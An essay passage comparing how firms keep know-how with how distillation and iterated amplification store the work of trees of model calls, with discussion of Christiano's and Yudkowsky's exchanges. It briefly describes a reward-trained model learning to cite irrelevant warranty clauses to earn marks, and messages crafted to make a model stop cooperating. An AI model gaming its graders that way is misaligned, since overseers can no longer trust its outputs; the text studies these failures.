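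Investment can also distort estimates of learning. In a 1997 version of his paper on learning, Thompson looked closely at Calship, one of the largest yards in the program. Output per worker rose impressively there, but the yard was also giving its workers more equipment and building ships that were more likely to develop serious fractures. In the published article, Thompson reports that estimates of learning across the program are sensitive to whether equipment data are included, and that part of the productivity gain came from letting quality fall. This casts doubt on estimates of forgetting too, because a researcher who overestimates what a yard learned cannot reliably estimate how much the yard forgot.

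This objection applies less to the L-1011, since the hours per plane rose for several years and Benkard allowed for changes in the model. But when demand fell, Lockheed cut production and laid off workers, and under seniority rules a layoff can also move the remaining workers to jobs that are new to them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* mentions a concern that firms' memory fades when production slows in a recession. If it does, idle skills, departing workers and reassigned workers may all contribute, and r alone cannot separate their effects.

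Thompson's estimates for the Liberty ships deserve more weight than earlier ones because he had better records of what the yards built. Together with Benkard's, they suggest that heavy manufacturers lose know-how slowly when production stops, at perhaps a few percent a month or less. They provide little evidence of where the remaining know-how was.

### A second shift of new workers

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a major car manufacturer's assembly plant. The records covered hundreds of operations on the production line and nearly 200,000 cars, and listed which operations had gone wrong on each car. They began when the plant started to build a newly redesigned model, so there was plenty to learn. The number of defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks.

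At first, the plant ran only one shift. Some weeks later, it added a second shift with different workers, who used the same line at another time of day. This made it possible to test whether the know-how behind the first shift's improvement was mainly in its workers or in the plant. If it was mainly in the workers, the second shift should have started with many defects and repeated the same learning curve. If it was mainly in the plant, the second shift should have started at about the defect rate the first shift had reached.

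When the new workers started, their defect rate was similar to the first shift's at that time, not to the rate at which the first shift had begun. Two other patterns were consistent with this. The operations that caused the most trouble on one shift also tended to cause the most on the other, although different people did them. And defects rose only slightly on days when many workers were absent.

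Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's workers were an important channel for knowledge but did not retain most of it. A worker might notice that a clip keeps breaking because she has to insert it at an awkward angle. She reports the problem, and an engineer changes the clip or the tool. After that, someone who has never seen a broken clip will also fit it correctly. Levitt and colleagues think this fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which turned workers' observations into changes that did not depend on those workers.

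The study is strong evidence because the new workers came in while the line and the car stayed the same. But it covers one plant in one year, and the plant chose when to start the second shift, presumably once the line was working well. The new workers also had help from the first shift and from the engineers, maintenance staff and managers who had been through the difficult early weeks. The results show that most new assembly workers can take over from others in a plant like this, but not what would happen if the engineers left as well.

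A workforce can also learn more than how to achieve a low defect rate. The second shift benefited from solutions to problems that others had found, but starting defect rates give little information about whether its workers were as good at finding the next problem.

### Know-how that arrives with people

In *Talking about routines in the field*, Narduzzo, Rocco and Warglien studied Omnitel, a new Italian mobile phone operator that had almost nothing in place, unlike the car plant, which already had a production system when the new workers arrived. Omnitel had to build a national network quickly in the mid-1990s to meet a legal deadline, and it installed over 600 radio stations in less than six months. It hired more than a hundred skilled technicians, most with experience in telecommunications but none with the digital system Omnitel used. One of the researchers spent six months in the field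 with two of their teams.

Omnitel got much of its early know-how by hiring people who had learned it elsewhere. Technicians who had worked with radio frequencies drew maps to trace a fault, while others worked from written information. The supervisors of its four geographical zones had even more influence. One came from an organization that relied on standard procedures, so he had detailed instructions written for each possible fault, some modeled on his former employer's. Another thought repairs required careful diagnosis, and his technicians shared notes and databases and coordinated informally.

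These differences persisted even though headquarters wanted all the zones to work alike. Each zone had invested in its own software and training, and its ways of reporting, scheduling and repairing faults fitted together, so it was hard to change one alone. Headquarters had also encouraged the zones to compete, and their managers discussed problems when they met but kept the solutions to themselves. A few people had brought in the know-how, but it soon became part of what everyone in a zone used and expected.

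The findings of Narduzzo and colleagues partly support Felin and Foss's claim that a firm can acquire a capability by hiring the right people. But hiring may not be the whole explanation, since the supervisors' habits spread to technicians who had never worked for the supervisors' former employers. The study covered only the company's first year of operations, so it cannot show whether a zone would have kept its style after its supervisor left.

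Omnitel also had a handbook from its equipment supplier, which technicians used in their training. Its advice for a station that had lost its signal completely was to replace the transmission board. That advice was often misleading, so experienced technicians developed a different way to fix the fault. Technicians who worked far from the others missed much of this kind of learning and had to rely on their own experience, and some developed overly simple ideas of what causes a fault. If the experienced technicians had left, the company would still have had the handbook but might have lost their better method.

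### What happens when workers leave

Studies of staff turnover test more directly whether departures do harm. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 samples and found that organizations with higher turnover tend to perform worse. The correlation is weak, at about −0.15, which means turnover accounts for about 2% of the differences in performance. It may also overstate the harm, because people leave organizations that are already doing badly. But a small average effect can include large losses in some workplaces and small ones in many others.

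Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed 268 stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but there was no measurable harm where managers insisted on the procedures. Stricter managers may also have been better managers in other ways, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference. Still, all the stores had the same written procedures, so having them was evidently not enough to prevent the harm from turnover.

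The losses are clearer when know-how belongs to particular people working together. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied American inventors whose collaborators died young. Early deaths rarely result from how well a team is doing, so they give better evidence of cause and effect than resignations do. Eight years later, the surviving co-inventors still had their own skills, but they earned about 4% less than comparable inventors, and their patents, weighted by citations from other patents, had fallen by about 15%.

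In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations she had recently performed there, but not with the number she had performed elsewhere. Part of her skill must therefore have depended on that hospital's staff, equipment or habits, and she would lose that part if she left.

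### What stays and what leaves

Know-how seems most likely to stay when somebody has built it into things the next worker will encounter anyway. The warranty company could program its computer to display the drawing whenever a clerk enters the valve supplier's name. Even if all four clerks then resigned in the same month, their successors would still compare each valve with its drawing. This resembles the car plant, where defects left traces that other people could measure and act on.

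Written procedures protect know-how less reliably, because they work only if they are right and people follow them. Becker and colleagues cite research on companies in France and Germany that adopted the same international quality standard. In France the standard reproduced the existing lines of authority, whereas in Germany it strengthened the independence of skilled workers. A successor could not have worked out either practice from the text of the standard alone.

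A firm is at greater risk of losing know-how that consists of judgment, or of what particular colleagues expect from each other. Such know-how can survive gradual departures, but few of these researchers observed a workplace that lost most of its experienced people at once. The car plant kept its first shift when it added the second, and even the inventors usually lost only one collaborator. If a warranty desk loses two of its four clerks in the same month, the evidence suggests that the checks built into its computer will survive, but there is much less reason to expect that anyone will still notice when a valve looks wrong.

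## How distillation stores the work of a tree

A developer can keep what a tree of calls has worked out by changing the model that every later call will use, much like building a check into the warranty desk's computer. She does this through distillation, which researchers first developed for the simpler purpose of making large models cheap enough to run.

### Copying a teacher's outputs

Averaging the predictions of several models almost always improves them, but running several models for every user takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained one small model to imitate a large model or a group of models. The small model is now usually called the student, and the model or group it imitates is called the teacher.

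Suppose a teacher looks at a smudged digit and gives a 70% chance that it is a 1, 25% that it is a 7 and 5% that it is a 4. An ordinary training example would come with just the right answer, 1. The teacher's percentages contain more information, because they also show that this digit looks more like a 7 than like a 4. Training pulls the student's percentages toward the teacher's by lowering a number called the loss:

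L = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃ + …)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each possible answer and q is the student's. If the student assigns probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% to the three digits, L is about 0.95. L is lowest, at about 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower L, and repeats this for many examples.

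A good teacher is often so sure of the right answer that its other percentages are almost zero. It may give a particular 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues brought out such differences with a setting called temperature, written T. A network first computes a score z for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

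T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. At a T of 20, the 3 in this example would get half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third as much. The student trains at the same high temperature, then returns to a T of 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digit recognition, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In speech recognition, a single model trained to match ten averaged models kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging.

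Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student's probabilities for 3 were then far too low, but after the researchers corrected this by changing one number, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small percentages the teacher gave to 3 when shown other digits. A student can therefore learn something that none of its examples shows directly, as long as the teacher has already learned it.

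Hinton and colleagues suggest treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They think people too readily identify it with the model's particular weights. Another model with quite different weights could share the same mapping, which explains how a small model can take over the knowledge of a large one. A student therefore counts as a good copy if it gives the same outputs, however it arrives at them.

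### A teacher made of copies

In iterated amplification, the teacher is an overseer who works with several copies of the student itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a working version. They call the overseer H and the model X, and they write Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a question Q from a large collection.
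2. Let the overseer ask a subquestion that would help her, and let a copy of X answer it. Repeat this a fixed number of times, so that she can choose each subquestion in the light of the answers so far.
3. Let her combine the subanswers into an answer A.
4. Train X to give A when it receives Q alone.
5. Start again with the improved X.

A human could not do the second and third steps for millions of questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore record the overseer's decisions on a small number of questions and train another model, H′, to imitate them. H′ then produces the examples X learns from in her place. The overseer still has to handle new questions from time to time, because X's subanswers change as it improves and H′ has to learn how she would respond to them.

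At first X answers at random, so the overseer can answer only the questions she could have answered without its help. X learns to answer those. It can then help her with simple subquestions, which lets her answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. At every point the overseer with her helpers is a little more capable than X alone, so X always has something to learn from her.

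Unlike a student that copies a large network, X usually receives one finished answer to each question, without percentages for the alternatives. It has to make up for this with many varied questions.

### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of puzzle, each with a known way to split a large instance into smaller ones.

| Puzzle | Question for the model | How the overseer splits it | Queries to the overseer |
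|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the rounds, then ask the same again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on two earlier ones? | Ask for the value of each, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
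| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point nearer to the labeled one and ask about that | 20,000 |

To find where an item is after 20 rounds of a shuffle, for example, the overseer asks X where it is after 10. If the answer is "position 7", she asks where an item that starts in position 7 is after 10 more rounds, so she never follows the item through all 20 rounds herself. Training started with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones whenever X predicted at least 85% of its target answers.

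Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary training, in which the model sees the correct answer to every puzzle. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The model learned almost as quickly with iterated amplification, which used no correct answers to the full puzzles, only the thousands of overseer queries in the table. This method needed about twice as much computation per question because the copies of X had to produce the training answers first.

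The results show that the loop can work without anyone supplying answers to the hard questions, but they are little evidence about work like a warranty clerk's. The overseer was a short computer program. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the researchers had not yet used a human because that would have introduced complications. Christiano and colleagues accept that the experiments are no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. The puzzles are also unusually uniform. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, note that the researchers trained a fresh model for each puzzle, and that each puzzle splits into smaller versions of itself. A warranty claim splits into different kinds of task, such as reading a photograph, looking up a date and interpreting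 a complaint.

### A tree of 121 calls

The method's main attraction is that it could fit the work of many calls into one. Suppose the pump company wants to know whether it should stop buying valves from its supplier. The top call splits this into three subquestions, about faults, costs and other suppliers, and each subquestion is split into three more until there are four levels below the top call. That makes 121 calls in total, and the company would have to pay for all of them every time it asked such a question.

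Iterated amplification gets the same answer without building this tree. This example assumes that a starting model X₀ can answer the simple questions at the bottom, that the overseer's splitting and combining counts as one call, and that distillation is perfect. In the first round, the overseer and three calls to X₀ answer questions one level up, and a developer trains X₁ to give those answers in one call. In the second round, the overseer consults X₁ three times. Each call to X₁ replaces four calls, so her answer matches that of a tree with 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 calls, although she has used only four.

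| Round | Calls in the tree that the new model matches | Calls needed for one training answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 121 | 4 |

After the fourth round, one call to X₄ gives the answer the whole tree would have given. Ten rounds would cover a tree of 88,573 calls, and twenty rounds a tree of more than five billion. In the limit, X would behave like HCH.

A developer needs many training answers in each round. With 100,000 questions a round, four rounds take 1.6 million calls, whereas building the full tree for 100,000 questions would take 12.1 million. The questions must also include the kinds that come up in the middle of the tree. If nobody trains X₂ on questions about other suppliers' delivery times, the overseer will get poor help with them in the third round, however well X₂ answers everything else. Christiano and colleagues leave the task of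 collecting a suitable set of questions to the designer of a realistic system.

Perfect distillation is a much stronger assumption. Evans and colleagues use multiplication to explain why. A person can work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and splitting those again until only the times table is left. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even when trained on correct answers. A larger network would help only up to a point. A network that answers immediately does a fixed amount of computation, while the work in a tree can grow exponentially with its depth. Evans and colleagues conclude that in general nobody can distill an exponentially large tree into a single call.

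Distillation can still succeed when a problem has a shortcut. All five puzzles in the 2018 experiments have direct solutions that a computer can run quickly, and the researchers pretended not to know them. This probably made the puzzles easier to distill than a question about suppliers would be. Evans and colleagues expect distillation to be imperfect in most cases and suggest, among other things, using the fast model where it is reliable and going back to the slower system where it isn't.

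### Go and Hex

Board games offer better evidence of how much a network can absorb, because researchers can measure its strength by having it play. A Go or Hex program can look ahead by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, runs more simulations on moves that have done well so far, and plays the move it has explored most. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used this kind of search as the teacher in a method they called expert iteration. A network learns to imitate the search, the search uses the network to pick out promising moves, and the next network learns from the improved search.

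They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In a first experiment, the teacher was a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, while another learned what share of the simulations each move had received. Both failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the network trained on the shares played better. As with the smudged digit, it helped to learn the teacher's second choices too. The network had learned when two moves were nearly equal, so its mistakes tended to be less serious.

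After further training, the second network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so it was about as strong as the search without looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and the new search won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the number of simulations would have given a win rate of only 56%. Distillation saved time and also made the next teacher much better, which iterated amplification requires.

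AlphaGo Zero, a program by the company DeepMind, used the same loop for Go on a far larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search with 1,600 simulations then produces better move probabilities, π. When the game is over, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers trained the network to reduce

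l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast with the actual result. The middle term is the distillation loss again, with the search as teacher, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The program started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind (2017) described it as learning from the strongest player in the world, AlphaGo itself.

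But even this network did not capture all of the search's skill. In a longer run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone reached 3,055. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games out of four. The network alone played well without searching, only slightly worse than the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. But the program still had to search during play to be the best in the world. The Hex network did better against its teacher partly because that teacher was a plain search, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search already used the network.

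Go also has an advantage over most work because its rules decide who has won. If the program picks up a bad habit, it loses games, and those losses enter the training. Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks without such a score, where what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the overseer splits questions and combines answers. If she never asks anyone to compare a valve with its drawing, each round will only train the model to refuse the same valid claims faster.

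### Copying an answer or earning a mark

So far, X has learned by imitating what the overseer and her helpers wrote. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use rewards instead. X would then write its own answers, the overseer and her helpers would score them, and reinforcement learning would make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Evans and colleagues also mention learning from rewards as a remedy when imitation does not copy the slower process well enough.

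A letter to a customer illustrates the difference. To train a model by imitation, the tree has to write good letters itself, whereas to train it with rewards, the tree only has to recognize them, which is often easier. A model trained with rewards may find better wording than the tree would have, but it may also find a way to get good marks for a bad letter. Suppose one helper checks that every refusal cites a clause of the warranty, but none checks that the clause applies. A model trained on these marks may learn to cite an impressive clause every time, whether or not it applies. A model that imitates the tree's letters has no such incentive, though it will copy any wrong citations they contain.

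Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification partly because they worried about this kind of failure, where training a system hard on a simple substitute for what people want can lead to harmful behavior. A mark from a whole tree of helpers is still a substitute, though a more careful one than a customer's star rating.

AlphaGo Zero combined imitation and reward in a way that mostly avoids the problem. The network learned its moves by imitating the search, and its reward came from the results of games, which are hard to fake.

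### Trying it with language models

Evans and colleagues wrote in July 2019 that nobody had yet published research on iterated amplification for tasks in ordinary language. Language models have since become good enough to split questions on their own, and researchers have tried parts of the loop.

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) uses amplification without distillation. One model gets separate instructions to split a task into parts, solve each part, and merge the solutions. This makes a tree with one level of splitting. Because the method works through instructions in the context, each new task has to go through the same steps.

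*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to also train a model to split questions into subquestions. The researchers reward one model for writing subquestions that help another model reach the right answer. The first model then writes subquestions for every question in the training set, and a distillation loss transfers their guidance to a reasoning model. Because the researchers already have the correct answers, their method is closer to AlphaGo Zero's than to one in which a human overseer has to decide what a good answer is.

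The words "distillation" and "amplification" can also refer to methods other than this loop. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses both for a method in which a smaller model learns from about five million records of a DeepSeek model working through tasks such as operating websites. The smaller model also learns to correct failed attempts with the help of a critique. Learning from a stronger model this way is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can improve by learning from a team of its own copies.

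The company Deep Cogito has come closer to the loop itself. Its models can reason at length before they answer, and it trains them to anticipate where their own reasoning would lead. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the company's largest model matched the version of DeepSeek R1 then available with reasoning 60% shorter. These are the company's own figures, and VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* also attributes the gains to internal benchmarks. One would expect the reasoning to get shorter if part of it had moved into the weights, but Deep Cogito also discouraged its largest model from meandering, which could shorten the reasoning by itself. The reasoning is also one long chain, more like a single worker thinking for an hour than a team dividing up a task.

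These projects make it plausible that language models can split tasks usefully and that training can move some of the benefit into the weights. They leave open whether this would work over many rounds, without reference answers, on the questions the 2018 proposal was meant for, which only a person's judgment can settle.

### What the weights keep

In the 2018 experiments, X trained only on questions and final answers, not on the subquestions or subanswers. It kept a mapping from questions to answers, which is available in full to every later call. Christiano and colleagues write that the splitting is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that X will usually solve the task in some other way.

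They consider this useful because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often inefficient. An experienced clerk can tell at a glance that a claim is fine, without the checklist she needed in her first week. But intermediate steps can also improve the work. *Lifecycle-Aware code generation* (2025) compares models that write a program directly from a request with models that first write detailed requirements and a design. Most models did better with the intermediate steps. The differences were small, about 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 on a score between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, which is not quite the same as whether it works. Deep Cogito remarks in a footnote that distillation without the written reasoning is not useful for its purpose, so developers may want to train on more than the final answers.

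A tree is also easier to update than a distilled model, because its steps can be changed one at a time. Suppose the pump company extends its warranty from two years to three. In the tree, one call looks up the terms, so someone can update the document it reads and the new terms will apply to every later claim. A distilled model that learned to pay or refuse claims directly has the two-year rule mixed in with everything else it learned about claims. It may go on refusing claims on valves in their third year until someone retrains it, unless the developer kept the terms in its context.

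Distillation discards the reasons for an answer along with the steps. The tree's transcript may show that it paid a claim because the valve did not match the drawing of 4781, but the training example contains only the claim and the decision to pay. If an auditor later asks why the model pays such claims, the model can produce an explanation, but this training has not taught it the real one. Clerks forget reasons too, but someone at the firm may remember them, or the old correspondence may survive. A developer can guard against the same loss by saving the transcripts.

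X loses the division of labor, but H′ has learned from the overseer's transcripts how to split questions and combine answers. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which a single model learns both to do this and to answer questions directly. Whether know-how about splitting survives therefore depends on what the developer trains and which models she keeps. If she discards H′ at the end because X is faster, she loses the ability to break down a hard new question.

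### One set of weights and four clerks

When two clerks at the warranty desk share know-how, the desk can lose it if one of them leaves. Calls to a distilled model all use the same weights, so any call can take over from any other, and no know-how is lost when a call ends. The model is also easier to copy, because a developer can duplicate its file exactly, whereas a firm's second plant rarely works exactly like its first.

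Christiano and colleagues also compare copies of X with a human team. Each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. The copies therefore don't need the truce that Nelson and Winter describe. They can also work one after another, and they don't have to be efficient as a team, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do just 10% better than one.

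The clerks' differences were useful, however, because one began to check drawings while the other three still trusted the labels. Four calls with the same weights will tend to rely on the same labels. Different instructions or documents can make them behave differently, but the developer has to think of this in advance.

The clerks also usually leave one at a time, while a company that switches to another developer's model replaces the model behind every call on the same day. That would be like losing all the clerks at once, with nobody left to train their replacements. The company can still keep the questions and answers used to train the old model and train the new one on them, much as a firm can use a working plant as a guide when it builds another. But the new model could learn from them only what someone had recorded.

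## What the next model has to learn from

The questions and answers that a company saves from an old model came from that model's own calls. Routines draw instead on what happened after people acted, such as whether a customer came back or a new part broke. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this history, and describe organizations as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior".

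### Lessons without the history

Levitt and March describe two main ways that direct experience changes routines. People use a routine more after it has met a target and less after it has missed one. They also search among alternatives and adopt a better one when they find it. Either way, they need a result to compare with the target. Some of the researchers Levitt and March review argue that important improvements in complex products come from the customers who use them. At the warranty desk, the first evidence of the misprint also came from a customer, the one who appealed with a receipt. The clerks might never have found it by rereading the warranty terms.

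A routine then passes on the lesson without the history. The clerk who joins in the seventh month checks drawings even though she has never seen a misprinted valve. Distillation also drops the reasons behind an answer, but the two stores differ in where the lesson came from.

Much of what happens to a firm never gets into its routines. Recording costs money, and firms often forecast the return on an investment without comparing the forecast with the actual return. Organizations also declare some decisions to be exceptions that set no precedent. If the pump company pays an appeal "as a gesture of goodwill", it discourages anyone from learning from the case.

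### Learning the wrong lesson

Experience can also mislead people. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused what. The warranty clerk came close to this when she blamed a warehouse mix-up after the first appeal. If she had asked the warehouse to sort its shelves again, the sorting would have seemed to work for some weeks, because no other appeal arrived until the third month, and the company might have made it a yearly habit.

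Such mistakes are likely when results depend little on what people do. In very good times almost any routine seems to succeed, so a firm commits to whatever it happened to do early on. In very bad times every routine seems to fail, and the firm keeps changing them.

Practice can mislead people too. In a competency trap, people get better at an inferior procedure by using it, so a superior one looks worse when they try it. The standard typewriter keyboard is an example. Clerks who have read thousands of labels read them fast, but they are slow the first fifty times they compare a valve with its drawing. A manager who tried the comparison for a week might well drop it.

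Three appeals are also very few to learn from, and people tend to pay too little attention to sample size. Levitt and March suggest that somewhat slow learning can be an advantage. The clerk, for example, would have changed the wrong thing if she had changed the desk's practice after one appeal.

Levitt and March still think the lessons in routines are an important basis of what organizations do well. They argue for comparing learning from experience with other ways of making decisions, which also go wrong. The warranty desk's alternative to learning from three appeals was to keep believing the label.

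### The misprint, step by step

We can follow the misprint through both stores with some invented numbers. In the first four months, 40 broken valves from this supplier come back marked 4781. Thirty are really 4718 and still under warranty. The other ten are the older part, which the supplier labeled before its template developed the fault. The desk refuses all 40 claims, and three customers appeal.

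The clerk who handles the appeals learns the lesson from the third one, when she remembers the other two and notices that all three valves came from the same supplier. She then starts checking valves that nobody has complained about. About three in four of those marked 4781 turn out to be 4718, which confirms her suspicion and shows how common the fault is.

In iterated amplification, the overseer asks her three subquestions, about the part number, the cover and the fault. The answers give her no reason to doubt the label, so she refuses the claim, and each round trains the next model to refuse such claims in a single call. The customer's appeal reaches the company weeks later, but the training procedure has no step for opening it. The tree therefore misses the misprint at this early point, however capable its calls are.

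A developer can add such a step in several ways, and they do not work equally well.

| What the developer adds | What the next model learns about valves marked 4781 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | To refuse the claim in one call |
| Each appeal, as a separate question for the tree | To refuse the claim, then pay if the customer appeals with a receipt |
| The final decision on every claim, as the right answer | To refuse the claim, since the company paid only 3 of 40 |
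| The three appeals together in one call, whose finding goes into the overseer's instructions | To compare the valve with its drawing, and pay if it is a 4718 |

The second method fails because the tree has the receipt and the drawing in front of it only when it handles an appeal.

The third method, training a model to predict the company's final decision, fails because most customers give up after a refusal, and the records count those refusals as correct. The model would give a valve marked 4781 a 7.5% chance of payment, although 75% of the owners deserve payment. A larger sample would not help, since 400 valves would probably yield about 370 refusals and 30 payments. The clerk avoided this problem by checking valves whose owners had not complained.

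With the fourth method, the lesson does get into the weights. The overseer now asks a fourth subquestion, about whether the valve in the photograph matches the drawing. The tree pays the valid claims, and distillation trains the next model on those decisions. So distillation can store the lesson once the tree applies it. But a person had to collect the appeals, compare them and change what the overseer asks, whereas the clerk did the equivalent without anyone telling her to. The company could automate much of this, for instance by having a call search the week's appeals for patterns, but it would still have to decide in advance which results to collect.

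### What more calls can add

A bigger tree would not solve the problem. Suppose two pump companies give a model exactly the same text and photographs, and the photographs show only the labels. The supplier's labels are right at one company and wrong at the other. Because the tree receives the same information from both, it is equally likely to refuse the claim at either company, whether it consists of four calls or five billion.

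A tree can still learn a good deal without new information. It may find that two clauses of the warranty, which no clerk has had time to compare, contradict each other. It may also have learned in training that suppliers sometimes misprint labels, and recommend that somebody check. Levitt and March describe a similar practice in organizations that supplement their limited experience of rare events with hypothetical histories. A tree could write thousands of these with little compute. But such histories introduce errors, and a list of possible misprints is useful mainly to someone who can inspect the valves.

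The results of AlphaGo Zero's own games corrected its mistakes, as customers correct a warranty desk's, so nobody had to gather outside evidence.

Agreement among many calls can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. Levitt and March warn that organizations learning from one another tend to overestimate how much experience they are drawing on when their experiences are not independent. Part of what each learns is what it already knew, repeated back by the others. If 121 calls with the same weights all treat the valve as a 4781 because of its label, the company still has only one piece of evidence. A model trained on their answer may become more confident in it without any new evidence about the valve.

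### A skill that cannot be split

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a related limit in a critique of iterated amplification, which was published with Christiano's replies in the text. One of his examples is a neural network that chooses somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network for 200 more steps, and repeats the procedure. Yudkowsky argues that if the first network would have stopped improving however long it ran, this loop will stop improving too, because it has no outside score to measure whether its moves have become better or worse.

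Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He does not consider this a strong objection, since he believes that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. That may be true of questions that thinking can settle, but thinking alone cannot settle whether a supplier's template swaps two digits.

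Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different difficulty. A translator has seen many English phrases with their French versions, and her brain has built a model of how they correspond. She cannot inspect this model and can use it only by reading a sentence and noticing what French comes to mind. If a tree of calls gives the first three words to one call and the next three to another, no call can apply the skill to the whole sentence.

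Christiano accepts this in *Universality and security amplification*, but still proposes to keep splitting tasks, for the sake of security. A long and unusual message could contain an argument or a trick that makes its reader stop cooperating with the user, and he hopes that short, common questions are too simple to do so. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly chosen questions contain no such attack, but would not assume this of 10³⁰. Splitting tasks further makes translation worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

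Christiano had earlier worked out a small mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f. She hears a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and then knows the value of f for that string. If every call lasts N seconds, no number of calls can compute f for a string of N + 1 digits, because the value for a long string has nothing to do with the values for its parts. Christiano thinks nothing of value is lost if f is just noise, but if f helps people make accurate predictions, a system without it could lose out to competitors that have it.

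An experienced clerk's sense that a valve looks wrong may be a skill of this kind. If separate calls examine the thread, the color and the length, each may return "normal". This loss comes from dividing the task so finely. A developer who is less worried about dangerous messages can give one call the whole photograph, and that call can then use whatever the model has learned about valves. Wei Dai's argument is therefore strong against the version of amplification that Christiano considers safest, but much weaker against trees in general.

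Christiano gives a second answer to the argument in the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's critique. He says that if a skill rests on facts about the world, a system can recover it only by going back to the world. But amplification was meant to arrive at a good policy for turning incoming data into behavior, not to encode such facts. Given enough bilingual texts, such a system could relearn French and retain it. The test is then whether enough people who had never studied French could work out how to translate it using those texts.

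This is a good defense of the purpose of amplification. It also includes the concession that matters at the warranty desk, because a policy for handling appeals has no effect until somebody sends it the appeals.

Wei Dai also asked why, if the impoverished overseer contributes so little, a developer would have a tree learn French from texts instead of training an ordinary model on the same texts. The same issue came up with chemistry. A model trained on measurements might easily learn to predict some property of a molecule, whereas a tree might first have to work through the quantum mechanics. One participant suggested that the overseer train such models and use them as tools. Christiano thought things could end up that way, although he expected to find a more natural arrangement. He added that if a system relies on a rule that works for reasons nobody understands, someone has to confirm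 that the rule is safe.

### Short lives and wide state

Other critics doubted that a tree could handle complicated knowledge even if it had all the data. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a person who knows arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and disappears at the end of it. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus to understand. He can picture them following instructions that together produce the invention, but none of them would know what they were doing.

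A commenter compared people in HCH to alchemists, who passed on their insights to the next generation but could each get only as far as one lifetime allowed. The limit would be far tighter if a "thought-lifespan" were thirty minutes instead of thirty years. The commenter thought a week might be enough if people could learn what others had found in a day or two, leaving five or six days for new work. If the field grew until catching up took the whole week, no one would have time to add to it.

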